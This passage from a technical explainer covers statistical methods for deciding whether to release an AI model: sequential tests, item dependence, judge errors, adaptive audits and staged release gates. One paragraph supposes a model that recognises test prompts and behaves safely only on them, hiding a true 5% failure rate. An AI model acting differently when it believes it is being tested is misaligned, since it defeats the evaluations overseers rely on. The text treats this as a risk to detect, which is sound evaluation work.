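Refitting the models on both sides, as described earlier, gives a generalised likelihood ratio. When every failure rate has a limit and each item tests one dimension, the joint test again reduces to separate tests. If all observed rates are below their limits, the joint ratio equals the smallest of the individual dimensions' ratios.

For a curved or weighted pass rule, the generalised ratio is a different test. It is intuitive because it measures how much worse the best unsafe explanation fits the data than the best safe one. However, a threshold of 20 is too low when both explanations are chosen to fit the data. The developer has to find a higher threshold by simulation over the whole boundary of the unsafe region, or rely on large-sample approximations that are poor for rare failures.

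In 2020, Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan proposed a way around this called universal inference. The developer splits the items into two halves and fits a statistical model to the results on the first half. The developer then calculates the probability of the second half's results under the fitted model, divides it by their highest probability under any unsafe model, and releases the AI model if the ratio is at least 20. If the AI model is unsafe, this ratio is at most the fitted model's likelihood divided by the true likelihood, which has an expected value of 1. The chance that an unsafe model reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, for any number of items and any shape of the unsafe region.

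The split is expensive. In one dimension, if every item is clean, the fitted failure rate is 0% and the second half needs 59 items, which makes 118 in total. A single failure in the second half would then reduce the score to zero. The sequential version wastes less, because it predicts each item from all the earlier ones. The developer might start from a guess equivalent to one failure in 100 earlier items, so that the predicted chance of failure is always

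$$\frac{1 + \text{failures so far}}{100 + \text{items so far}}.$$

With this rule, release takes 69 clean items, compared with 73 when the safe rate is fixed at 1%, because the prediction improves during a clean run. After one failure, release takes 121 clean items with this rule and 112 with the fixed rate. The test remains safe with any starting guess, though a bad one makes it slower.

Universal inference has another drawback when applied jointly to several dimensions. The best-fitting unsafe model is picked after the results are in, so its failure rates in all the other dimensions can be fitted to the data, while the developer has to predict those rates. Each added dimension therefore lowers the score. A model needs 82 clean items in each dimension when there are two, and 356 in each when there are ten. A developer with a limit on every rate can avoid this by computing the score separately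 for each dimension and taking the minimum, which brings the requirement back to 69. The joint version makes more sense for a complicated pass rule, such as a weighted total of harms with a different set of items for each harm, provided the developer can find the best-fitting unsafe model.

### Combining scores for release and for blocking

To decide on release, the developer should use the minimum of the separate scores. To raise an alarm that *some* limit has been broken, the developer should test the null hypothesis that every limit holds. Each dimension then needs a score that grows when failures are too frequent, and the developer should use the average of these scores.

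For a 5% limit, the developer could score each risk by the likelihood ratio of a 10% failure rate to a 5% one. The score doubles after a failure and falls by about 5% after a clean item. If every rate is at or below 5%, no score is expected to grow, so neither is their average. An alarm that goes off when the average reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however the failures are related. With a single risk, a model with a 10% failure rate triggers the alarm after about 145 items. With three risks, if only one score grows, it may have to reach 60 to bring the average to 20, which takes about 198 items.

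Averaging also improves the decision to block a model. In the three-dimension example with the conservative boundaries, a test blocks when its inverse likelihood ratio reaches 30 (a likelihood ratio of 1/30). If every failure rate is at or below its acceptable level, each inverse ratio is a test supermartingale, and so is their average. The developer can therefore block the model when the three inverse ratios add up to 30, an average of 10, and the probability of a false block is still at most 10%.

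This rule never blocks later than the separate tests, and sometimes it blocks earlier. Suppose a model fails two of its first 14 malware items and two of its first 14 leak items. Each inverse ratio is then about 15.2, and their sum exceeds 30. The separate tests would need a third failure in one dimension to block. The rule needs no information about how failures coincide, so a developer who already keeps the separate scores loses nothing by using it.

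### The probability that every limit holds

A Bayesian developer would calculate the probability, given the results, that all the failure rates are below their limits. Suppose the prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each dimension, independently of the others. After n clean items in a dimension, the probability that its failure rate is below 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. For 71 clean items this is 97.5%, so the probability that all three rates are below 5% is 0.975³, or 92.7%. To reach 95%, the model needs 79 clean items in each dimension.

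The separate tests need no such adjustment because their 5% bound limits how often an unsafe model would pass, however many tests there are. But the posterior probability describes the developer's remaining doubt about this model, which grows with each added dimension because each is another way the model could be unsafe. With ten dimensions at 97.5% each, the probability that all the limits hold is 78%.

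How fast the doubts about the three rates accumulate depends on the prior. If the developer believed that the rates were closely linked, the joint probability that all three meet their limits could be as high as 97.5%. However the rates are linked, it cannot be lower than 92.5%, because the combined doubt is at most the sum of the three 2.5% doubts, or 7.5%.

The result also depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives each rate only a 5% chance of being below 5%, so the probability that all three limits hold is 1 in 8,000 before testing. A more optimistic prior, equivalent to one failure in 100 earlier items in each dimension, raises that probability to 98.1%, which would justify release with no testing at all. In universal inference, such a guess affects only the speed of the test.

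Polson and colleagues give the Bayesian rule for acting on such a probability, which depends on how bad each of the two errors is. If a false release is 19 times as bad as a false block, the developer should release the model when the odds that it is safe reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Under the uniform prior, the odds start at 1 to 7,999, so the results have to multiply them by about 152,000. The rule is sensible if the prior and the relative weight given to the errors are realistic, but it does not limit the false release rate for a particular unsafe model.

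In one dimension with a uniform prior, the probability reaches 95% after 58 items with no failures, or after 92 items with one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has a 7.8% chance of passing in one of these two ways. It could also pass later with more failures, and if testing continued without limit, it would be certain to pass eventually.

The following table shows how many clean items each method needs in each dimension when the model has no failures and each item tests one dimension.

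| Method | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions | Holds false release to 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest likelihood ratio | 73 | 73 | 73 | Yes |
| Smallest universal-inference score | 69 | 69 | 69 | Yes |
| Equal mixture, corrected threshold | 90 | 100 | 129 | Yes |
| Universal inference on all dimensions jointly | 82 | 99 | 356 | Yes |
| 95% posterior probability, uniform priors | 71 | 79 | 102 | No |

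### The dispute over more powerful tests

The separate-test rule is very strict for models that are close to several limits at once, and statisticians have long tried to make it less strict without raising α. In 1989, Roger Berger, who had proposed the rule for testing fabric, published tests with the same α and a higher probability of passing a good candidate.

The fixed test of 153 items shows how this is possible. With two dimensions, the rule passes a model that fails at most three items in each. Suppose the developer also passes a model with exactly four failures in each. If failures in the two dimensions are independent, the highest probability of false release rises only from 4.94% to 4.95%, because a model that should not be released rarely gets exactly four failures in both. A model with a 1% failure rate in each dimension now passes 87.0% of the time instead of 86.8%.

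The new test is slightly more powerful and still within its error bound, but some of its results are strange. It passes a model with four malware failures and four leak failures, but not one with four malware failures and only three leak failures.

With normally distributed measurements, the gain and the strangeness are both larger. Each dimension's score is the number of standard errors by which the measured rate is below its limit. The separate-test rule requires both scores to exceed 1.645. To extend it, the developer divides the positive scores into ten bands, so that a model exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of scoring in each band, and passes a model whenever both scores are in the same band.

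If the malware rate is at its limit, the malware score has a 5% chance of landing in the same band as the leak score, whichever band that is, so the bound on false release holds. A model at both limits now passes 2.5% of the time instead of 0.25%. But the lowest band runs from 0 to 0.13, so a model that scores 0.1 on both passes with almost no evidence that it meets either limit. A model with a malware score of 0.1 and a leak score of 3 does not pass, although its leak result is much better.

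Michael Perlman and Lang Wu criticized such tests in 1999 in *The Emperor's New Tests*. The standard method in the disputed problems was the likelihood ratio test, which here amounts to the separate-test rule. Critics had called it inferior because other tests with the same α were more powerful everywhere. Perlman and Wu replied that the more powerful tests were flawed because they could lead to conclusions that the data did not support, and that more power at the same α is not a sufficient reason to prefer a test.

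For release decisions, their argument is convincing. A developer would have to explain to a regulator why a model passed with results that barely met either limit, and the only answer would be that unsafe models rarely produce such results. Pointing to the 5% error rate is also a weak defence, because that rate depends on the two sets of results being independent. If a grader scores the same 153 responses for malware and leaks, and every response that fails one check also fails the other, a model with a 5% failure rate passes the extended fixed test 11.5% of the time but the separate-test rule only 4.9% of the time.

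## Checking that the test items support the calculation

The tests described so far depend on one condition, that an unsafe model has at least a 5% chance of failing each new item, whatever the earlier results were. Developers can break this condition by how they order, write or score the items, and the running total often does not show that they have.

### The order of the items

Test sets often come sorted by topic or difficulty. Suppose a malware set has 500 easy items, which the model never fails, and 500 hard ones, of which it fails 10%. Its failure rate is 5%, so it is unsafe. If the easy items come first, the model always passes the first 73, so the developer always releases it.

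A plot of cumulative failures from a full run would show the problem, because the line would stay flat for 500 items and then climb. A sequential test stops before the climb begins, so the developer has to check the order of the file before testing.

The remedy is to define the pool of items the failure rate refers to and draw from it at random. Each draw then has a 5% chance of being an item the model fails, even though the items differ in difficulty.

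If the developer draws items without putting them back, the failure rate among the remaining items shifts slightly. In a pool of 1,000 items with 50 failures, it rises from 5% to 5.4% after 70 clean draws. If the model always gives the same result on the same item, the developer can account for this shift by using the remaining rate instead of 5% in each update. Release then takes 70 clean items instead of 73.

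### Paraphrases and repeated answers

Test authors often write several versions of one prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect, the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ within a group, the design effect is

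$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each prompt has ten paraphrases and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average result is 3.7 times what it would be with independent items (the design effect), so 100 items carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

Dependence between test items greatly increases the risk of false release. Under the beta-binomial model, a standard model for grouped yes-or-no results, an AI model with a 5% failure rate passes all ten paraphrases in a family 80% of the time, compared with 60% if the items were independent. If the developer tests one family after another, the AI model's chance of passing 73 items in a row rises from 2.4% to 19%.

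The simplest remedy is to use one version of each prompt, in which case release requires 73 different prompts. A developer who wants to keep all ten versions can treat each family as one item and use the earlier score for average failure rates, with Y as the share of the ten versions that fail. Release then requires 62 families with no failures, and a family with one failure cancels the evidence from about one family with none.

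Dividing the number of items by the design effect is cruder than modelling the grouping directly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the division a first-order heuristic and recommends the direct approach.

Correlations this large occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Grouping is less of a problem when comparing models, because they all answer the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out.

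The effective number of items also depends on what is being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer therefore needs to estimate a separate correlation for each risk dimension. Each estimate requires a test run with a fair number of failures, because a run without failures can't show whether they cluster.

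Sampling several answers to the same prompt raises the same problem. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users. A developer should decide before testing whether an item is a prompt or a response, and state the limit in the same unit.

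### Errors in scoring

Graders make mistakes, and many developers now use a language model as the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to convert a failure limit into a limit on the share of responses that the judge flags. If the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of clean responses, a failure rate of r becomes a flag rate of

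$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,r.$$

A judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean responses will flag, on average, 4.95% of responses at the unsafe failure rate of 5% and 1.79% at the safe rate of 1%. The unsafe rate hardly changes because the missed failures and false flags nearly cancel. The safe rate almost doubles, which brings the two hypotheses closer together. By Wald's approximation, a test between the new rates takes about 171 items on average for a good model, instead of 96.

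If the developer ignores the judge's errors and keeps the original updates, the test blocks about 32% of good models instead of 10%, by the same approximation.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. The table shows how scoring errors affect the running example, and its last row assumes a judge that wrongly flags 30% of clean responses.

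| Scoring | Flag rate of an unsafe model (5%) | Flag rate of a good model (1%) | Average items for a good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5% | 1% | 96 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.95% | 1.79% | 171 |
| Same judge, with people checking every flagged response | 4% | 0.8% | 121 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 30% | 32.5% | 30.5% | 2,600 |

Having people check flagged responses is an improvement that takes little work if the judge raises few false alarms. For a good model in the third row, people would read fewer than 2% of the responses. With the judge in the last row, they would read more than 30%.

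All these figures assume that the developer knows the judge's error rates. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, not 80%, an unsafe model's flag rate is 3.95%, and a test designed for 4.95% with no lower boundary eventually releases the model about 23% of the time. With the judge in the last row, even a small error in the assumed rates can invalidate the test. If that judge's false-flag rate were three percentage points lower than assumed, it would flag an unsafe model slightly less often than the developer expects it to flag a good one.

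Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled responses and make the passing threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose people label 1,000 responses, 50 of them failures, and the judge scores another 10,000. If the judge is estimated to flag 80% of failures and 1% of other responses, the model passes when the judge flags fewer than 4.18% of the 10,000. The threshold would be 4.59% if the error rates were known exactly.

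Their method uses a fixed number of items. In a sequential test, the developer could instead use cautious bounds on the judge's error rates. If the judge catches at least 70% of failures and might never flag a clean response, an unsafe model's flag rate is at least 3.5%. The developer could reserve 1 percentage point of the 5% false-release allowance for the chance that these bounds are wrong, and run the test at 4%. If the good model's flag rate is still 1.79%, the test takes about 490 items on average.

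The labelled responses should come from the model under test and cover every risk dimension. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varied by category of harm and examined how it changes with the model and type of attack. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges on about 350 prompts in six languages and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated harms. A judge calibrated on malware may therefore miss many more failures in medical advice, which would invalidate the false-release bound for that dimension.

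Asking the same judge several times helps less than it seems to, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments. If five verdicts on one response have a correlation of 0.5, they provide less information than two independent verdicts.

### Rare harms

A limit of 5% is far too high for the most serious harms. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 50,000, each clean item adds only 0.00008 to the running total. Release takes about 36,000 clean items with Wald's approximate boundary, or 37,400 with the threshold of 20. A model at the acceptable rate needs about 50,000 items on average, by Wald's approximation.

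Public test sets are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails one item in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Passing them all shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence.

Scoring errors increase the number of test items needed. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean responses, it flags 1.008% of all responses when the model is at the risk limit and 1.002% when it is at the acceptable level. Telling these rates apart takes about 12 million items on average. When harms are rare, people therefore need to check the flagged responses, which number about 500 in a test of 50,000 items.

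Kaur suggests using more discriminating tests instead of ever larger ones. One example is a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks to the model's answers. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety, and two independent ones give 81, which is above the threshold of 20. If a fixed set of prompts had to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, it would need about 4,400 items without a failure to reach a ratio of 9.

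The campaign counts as one item, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Kaur's rates are illustrative. To justify them, a developer would have to run the campaign on models known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones, and few laboratories report the results of doing so.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

A random sample from the pool estimates the failure rate in the pool, which may differ from the rate in use. Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, because the comparison covered ordinary users, not attackers. But without some assumption linking test prompts to real ones,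 a benchmark run with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose its true failure rate is 5%, but it recognises 80% of the test items as tests and never fails those. The measured rate is then 1%, which is the acceptable level. Adding more items like these would make the developer more confident in the 1% figure without correcting the error.

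The running total does not show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To check, the developer can compare obvious test prompts with prompts rewritten to look like ordinary conversations, and treat a higher failure rate on the rewritten ones as a warning. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests, because it may have recognised both kinds of prompt as tests.

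### Choosing items in response to earlier results

Many testers ask more chemistry questions when a model gets one wrong, rather than drawing items at random. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the results no longer estimate the average failure rate. A tester who instead moved away from topics where the model failed could release an unsafe model.

Zhou and colleagues, whose test for weak subgroups came up earlier, examine what such a search can establish. At each step, an auditor (a person or a program) uses all earlier results to choose a subgroup of inputs, then draws an item from it at random. A subgroup is a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and the system's average score in it is below a threshold q. Zhou and colleagues test two null hypotheses at the same time.

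The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The score for testing it is a likelihood ratio that grows when the system makes mistakes. With a threshold of 85% accuracy and an alternative of 75%, a wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. Six wrong answers in a row are enough to raise the score above 20, which rejects the null.

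An auditor may need many items to find the weak subgroup, and by then a score that started at the first item may have lost most of its value. Zhou and colleagues therefore start a new score at every item and add the scores together, using weights fixed beforehand that sum to at most 1. They also replace the fixed 75% with an estimate from earlier results, as in sequential universal inference. Both changes keep the score a valid e-process.

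The *auditor's null* is that the auditor will find a failure mode within a budget of m items and choose only failing subgroups from then on. If the test rejects this null, the system passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject this null before item m with a probability above α, because until then an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have produced exactly the same results as one who never will. The second score therefore starts at item m and grows when the system answers correctly. Both scores use the full threshold of 20 because the two nulls can't both be true.

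On its own, a pass shows only that at least one subgroup chosen from item m onwards met the threshold. To certify that no failure mode exists, the auditor must be what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the average score in the chosen subgroups eventually settles below q. They prove that for such an auditor, as the budget grows without limit, the null is true exactly when a failure mode exists. This result concerns the limit, so a pass with a budget of 40 items does not bound the probability of releasing a flawed system at 5%.

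The experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. Accuracy in biology and physics was at or above the 85% threshold. In chemistry it was 25% to 40% in the worst setting, 60% to 77% in the mildest flawed setting, and 92% to 96% in the setting with no failure mode. The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that predicted from a question's text where the system would fail. Each audit had a budget of 40 items before the auditor's null hypothesis came under test, and a maximum of 250 items. The experiment repeated each setting 100 times.

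The score with both improvements found failure modes most often. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup from the start could prove it existed with 15 to 25 items. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed flawed systems because they rarely found the weakness. When there was no failure mode, the methods passed the system at high rates, though the better auditors needed more items. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

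A second experiment audited a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in the worst category, and 11 categories were below the threshold of 83%. The adaptive auditor had no advance information about which categories were weak, but it sampled them more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

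An adaptive audit is most useful in a release decision as an additional reason to block. The developer can require the model to pass the separate tests on randomly drawn items and also block it if the audit finds a failure mode. The audit can then only prevent releases, so the bound on false release still holds, but the audit adds its own chance of a false block.

### Using cheap guesses to save expensive scoring

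Adaptive testing can also estimate the average failure rate if the developer knows the probability of choosing each item and corrects for it. *CELEUS* (2026) combines this idea with surrogate scores, which are guesses, made with little compute, at the results of items the developer has not yet scored. A much smaller language model can help supply them.

For a pool of N items, the method computes a new estimate of the pool's average after each item:

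$$\frac{\text{known results} + \text{guesses for the rest}}{N} + \frac{\text{new result} - \text{its guess}}{N \times \text{probability of choosing it}}.$$

The first part of the estimate fills in the missing results with guesses, and the second corrects for errors in the guesses. If a selected item had a 1-in-100 chance of selection, the error in its guess counts 100 times. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true pool average, however bad the guesses are. The method gives items a higher chance of selection when their guesses seem more likely to be wrong, which makes the estimate more precise, but every item keeps some minimum chance.

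An e-process then tests every possible value of the average, and the values it has not rejected form a confidence interval. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true value throughout the run, so the developer can stop once it is narrow enough. Poor guesses make the test slower but don't invalidate it.

The experiments stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of scored items across six model pairs, each with a large model and a small surrogate. It compares the method with a standard e-process that draws items at random.

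| Data set | Items in the pool | Standard e-process | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

Surrogates and selective sampling account for only part of the saving. A version with neither saved 37% to 46% because it makes better use of results from a finite pool. In a separate simulation, the CELEUS interval missed the true value in 2.1% of runs, within the guaranteed limit of 5%. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it in 16.1%, apparently because it used the same results to group the items and to compute the interval.

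The test most like a release decision measured the toxicity of a large model's text on a pool of 99,442 prompts. *CELEUS* needed a median of 529 scored items, 29% fewer than the standard e-process. These figures may make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had tuned one setting on the same pool. The average toxicity score was 4.7%, so an interval 5 points wide could not show whether it was below a 5% limit.

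A developer could use the same interval with a different stopping rule and release the model only when the upper end is below 5%. An unsafe model can then pass only if the interval excludes the model's true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each risk needs its own interval, but as with the separate tests, α does not need to be divided among them.

For the conclusion to hold beyond the pool, the items must be a random sample of the intended use. The method also widens the interval to allow for chance differences between the pool and that use, and it widens it more for smaller pools. For a score between 0 and 1, this adds about 0.5 percentage points on each side with 100,000 items and 4.7 points with 1,000. Adding 4.7 points leaves almost no room below a 5% limit, even if the model passes every item.

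## Spreading the decision over stages of release

The most representative test items come from real use, which begins only after a release. Developers can therefore widen access in stages and test the model again before each expansion. A gate is the rule for whether the model may move to the next stage.

The table shows one possible design for the running example, which has three risk dimensions, each with a limit of 5% and an acceptable level of 1%. The numbers of responses are illustrative.

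| Stage | Users | Responses | Evidence that opens the stage | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | 10,000 | Three separate tests on written items | 5% for a wrong opening |
| Limited access | A random 1% of intended users | 1 million | Three tests on fresh items, some modelled on staff use | 5% for a wrong opening |
| General access | All intended users | 100 million | Three tests on graded responses from limited access | 5% for a wrong opening |
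| Monitoring | All intended users | Continuing | None (an alarm test can end access) | 5% for a false rollback |

General access requires passing all three gates, each tested at 5%. A model that is unsafe for the general public therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching general access, because it must pass the last gate. The chance of wrongly opening *any* stage is also at most 5%, as with hypotheses tested in a fixed order, because each gate can open only after the one before it.

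Clinical trials use the same procedure, called gatekeeping, which Feng, Emerson and Simon describe in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). A developer who fails a gate, changes the model and tests again is no longer following this procedure and needs a further correction.

Any of the nine tests can stop a good model, so the bound on false block, β, must be divided among them from the start. An equal division gives each test 1.1%. By Wald's approximation, a good model then needs about 117 items per test, compared with 111 for a single gate with three tests.

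### How much harm each gate can let through

A model that passes an early gate is released at that stage and can cause failures there. Suppose 5% of a model's responses fail in one dimension at every stage. If released, it would produce 500 failures in internal use, 50,000 in limited access and 5 million in general access. If each gate uses new test items and has a 5% chance of passing this model, the model reaches the three stages with probabilities of 5%, 0.25% and 0.0125%, and the expected numbers of failures are 25, 125 and 625. If the developer instead reused the first gate's results at the other two, a model that passed the first gate by chance would pass all three, and the expected number of failures in general access would be 250,000.

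The early gates offer much less protection if the model fails only with real users. It may then pass the first two gates every time, because they use written items. Limited access would produce 50,000 failures before the last gate could stop it.

A smaller stage can prevent most of this harm. The last gate needs a few hundred graded responses, which the developer can collect without serving a million. If the stage served 10,000 responses, the same model would cause 500 failures. Capping the number of responses served, known as an exposure budget, limits the harm from a wrong decision, whereas α limits only how often wrong decisions happen. For very rare harms, these two limits conflict, because the test itself needs tens of thousands of responses.

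### When evidence carries over

A failure rate depends on the model, its safeguards and its users. If all three stay the same, the developer can continue the running score from the previous stage. If any of them changes, the failure rate may change too, so the score has to start again at 1.

The design gives limited access to a random 1% of users because their prompts are a random sample of what everybody will ask, so their results apply to general access. Results from staff and volunteers may not, because they are not a random sample of users. Suppose a limited release goes only to English speakers, and the model fails on 1% of their prompts. General access adds other languages, which make up 20% of all prompts, and the model fails on 25% of those. The overall failure rate rises to 5.8%, which no amount of evidence from the limited release would have shown.

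If a developer adds a filter that can only withhold responses, earlier evidence that the failure rate is below the unsafe level still counts, because the filter cannot raise that rate. This assumes that a refusal is never itself a failure, which may be wrong for medical advice, and that users do not respond to refusals by finding more dangerous ways to ask. The developer needs a new test after removing a filter or giving the model a new tool.

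When the failure rate is the same at every stage, the developer can use one running likelihood ratio throughout, with a higher threshold for each stage. Suppose every stage uses a random sample of the same users, and the first test items are prompts recorded from an earlier model. The developer could open the three stages when the likelihood ratio reaches 5, 500 and 50,000. By Ville's inequality, a model with a failure rate at the limit reaches these thresholds with probabilities of at most 20%, 0.2% and 0.002%. Such a model would cause 500, 50,000 and 5 million failures in the three stages, so the expected harm from each stage is at most 100 failures.

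The stricter thresholds require 40, 151 and 263 items in each dimension if the model fails none of them. The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the exposure, so a hundredfold increase in users requires only about 112 more items without a failure.

### Testing a new version after a failure

A developer whose model fails will usually change it and test the new version. If five unsafe versions each take an independent test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With enough attempts, at least one unsafe version is almost certain to pass.

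To keep the total at 5%, the developer can give each attempt a smaller share of the error budget. One possible rule gives attempt number k

$$\alpha_k = 5\% \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

because the shares then add up to exactly 5% over an unlimited number of attempts.

| Attempt | Share of the 5% | Clean items needed in each dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 85 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 119 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 138 |
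| 4 | 0.19% | 152 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 163 |

The bound holds however similar the versions are. As before, the developer does not divide an attempt's share among the three dimensions. Splitting the 5% equally among five attempts would require 112 clean items each time, but would leave none of the 5% for a sixth attempt.

Each version needs new test items, because once a developer has repaired the failures found in one set, the model's results on that set no longer show how often it fails elsewhere. If the developer tests the same version for longer, it can continue that version's score without using any more of the budget, as long as it does not reset the score to 1.

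The same declining budget has to apply to a developer who fixed the problem and one who kept trying until something passed, because both have the same record of failed tests. This could be seen as unfair to the first developer, whose good fifth version needs about 271 items on average after four bad ones, compared with 121 if it were the only version. Deciding when a new budget may begin is harder. If every change of name counts as a new model, the declining shares have no effect.

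### Approving updates to medical software

Medical regulators face this question with software that learns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved "locked" algorithms, which could not change without a new review. In 2019, it proposed letting manufacturers agree in advance on what they might change and how they would check each change. The FDA did not specify the checks, so Feng and colleagues compared several automatic approval policies in simulations.

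In their scheme, an update is acceptable if it is better than a reference version on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. Like Spotify's relative margins, this allows gradual drift, which is called "bio-creep" in drug trials.

One simulation used a diagnostic tool with a margin of 5 percentage points. The proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25 points, and doing the reverse. Under a policy that compared each update with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

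Comparing every update with the original version prevented most of this decline, but it failed in another simulation, where the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original version was so much weaker than its successors that almost any update passed. This policy approved 43 versions on average and ended at 75% on both measures, while stricter policies ended at 80%.

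An absolute risk limit has the same weakness. A 5% limit prevents the failure rate from creeping past 5%, but a developer could still replace a model that fails 0.5% of the time with one that fails 4% of the time. A developer who wants to keep past gains needs a second condition, such as a limit on how much worse a new model can be than the best earlier release.

The policy that best controlled bad approvals compares each update with all previously approved versions, from oldest to newest. It uses gatekeeping, so each comparison gets the full α assigned to that update. It also limits the total α used within a moving window of time. Each update uses part of this total, which becomes available again when the update's test leaves the window. Without a window, the available α would shrink until almost no update could pass, which statisticians call "alpha-death".

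Bad approvals can still accumulate across windows. Feng and colleagues allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 time points, which could add up to about two over ten windows. They conclude that neither this policy nor a more lenient variant they tested can control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. One solution they suggest is a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

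Strict control also slows progress. When every proposal was a large improvement, average performance over the run was 75% under the all-versions policy, 77% when proposals were compared with the latest version, and 79% when every update passed automatically.

These results assume a stable population. When the ranking of the versions changed over time, the all-versions policy approved updates that looked good only temporarily, and the final tool was worse than if it had approved none. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier error control requires data from the same distribution over the whole period, which a widely used AI model is unlikely to provide.

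### Choosing among safeguard settings

Between stages, a developer may adjust a safeguard, for example by choosing among ten settings of a filter. Each setting gives the system different failure rates. If the developer tests all ten at the 5% level and uses any that passes, the chance of choosing an unsafe one can be far above 5%, just as it can when testing repeated versions.

Learn-then-Test treats the choice of settings as a multiple testing problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the method for settings that a developer can change after training. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its risk is above the limit. The method keeps only the settings for which it can reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of settings tested. The developer may then choose the most useful of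 these settings, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

A setting must meet every risk limit, so the correction applies to the ten settings but not to the three dimensions. Dividing 5% by ten gives each setting 0.5%, and a setting with no failures then needs 129 items in each dimension instead of 73.

If the settings have a natural order, gatekeeping removes even this penalty. The developer starts with the strictest filter, tests each setting at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. But a stricter filter may reduce malware failures while making medical answers dangerous by cutting them off, so one order may not suit every risk. Pareto Testing, a 2023 extension of Learn-then-Test, uses part of the data to find settings that no other setting beats on every measure. It ranks those settings and tests them in order on the rest of the data.

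The sequential version, adaptive Learn-then-Test, uses e-processes and lets the developer choose which settings to test next as results come in, so most of the grading can go to promising settings. In the example, each setting's score would be the smallest of its three likelihood ratios, and the developer could use any setting whose score reaches 200.

Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *MultiRisk* that the correction for multiple testing is too conservative for filters that act one after another. In their system, a response passes through a series of checks, and the first check it fails determines the outcome, such as a refusal or a warning. The provider sets a risk limit for each check and chooses the thresholds in order. Raising a threshold can lower that check's own risk but never raise it, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. In an experiment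 on a language model with two safety constraints and one uncertainty constraint, the method kept each risk close to its target.

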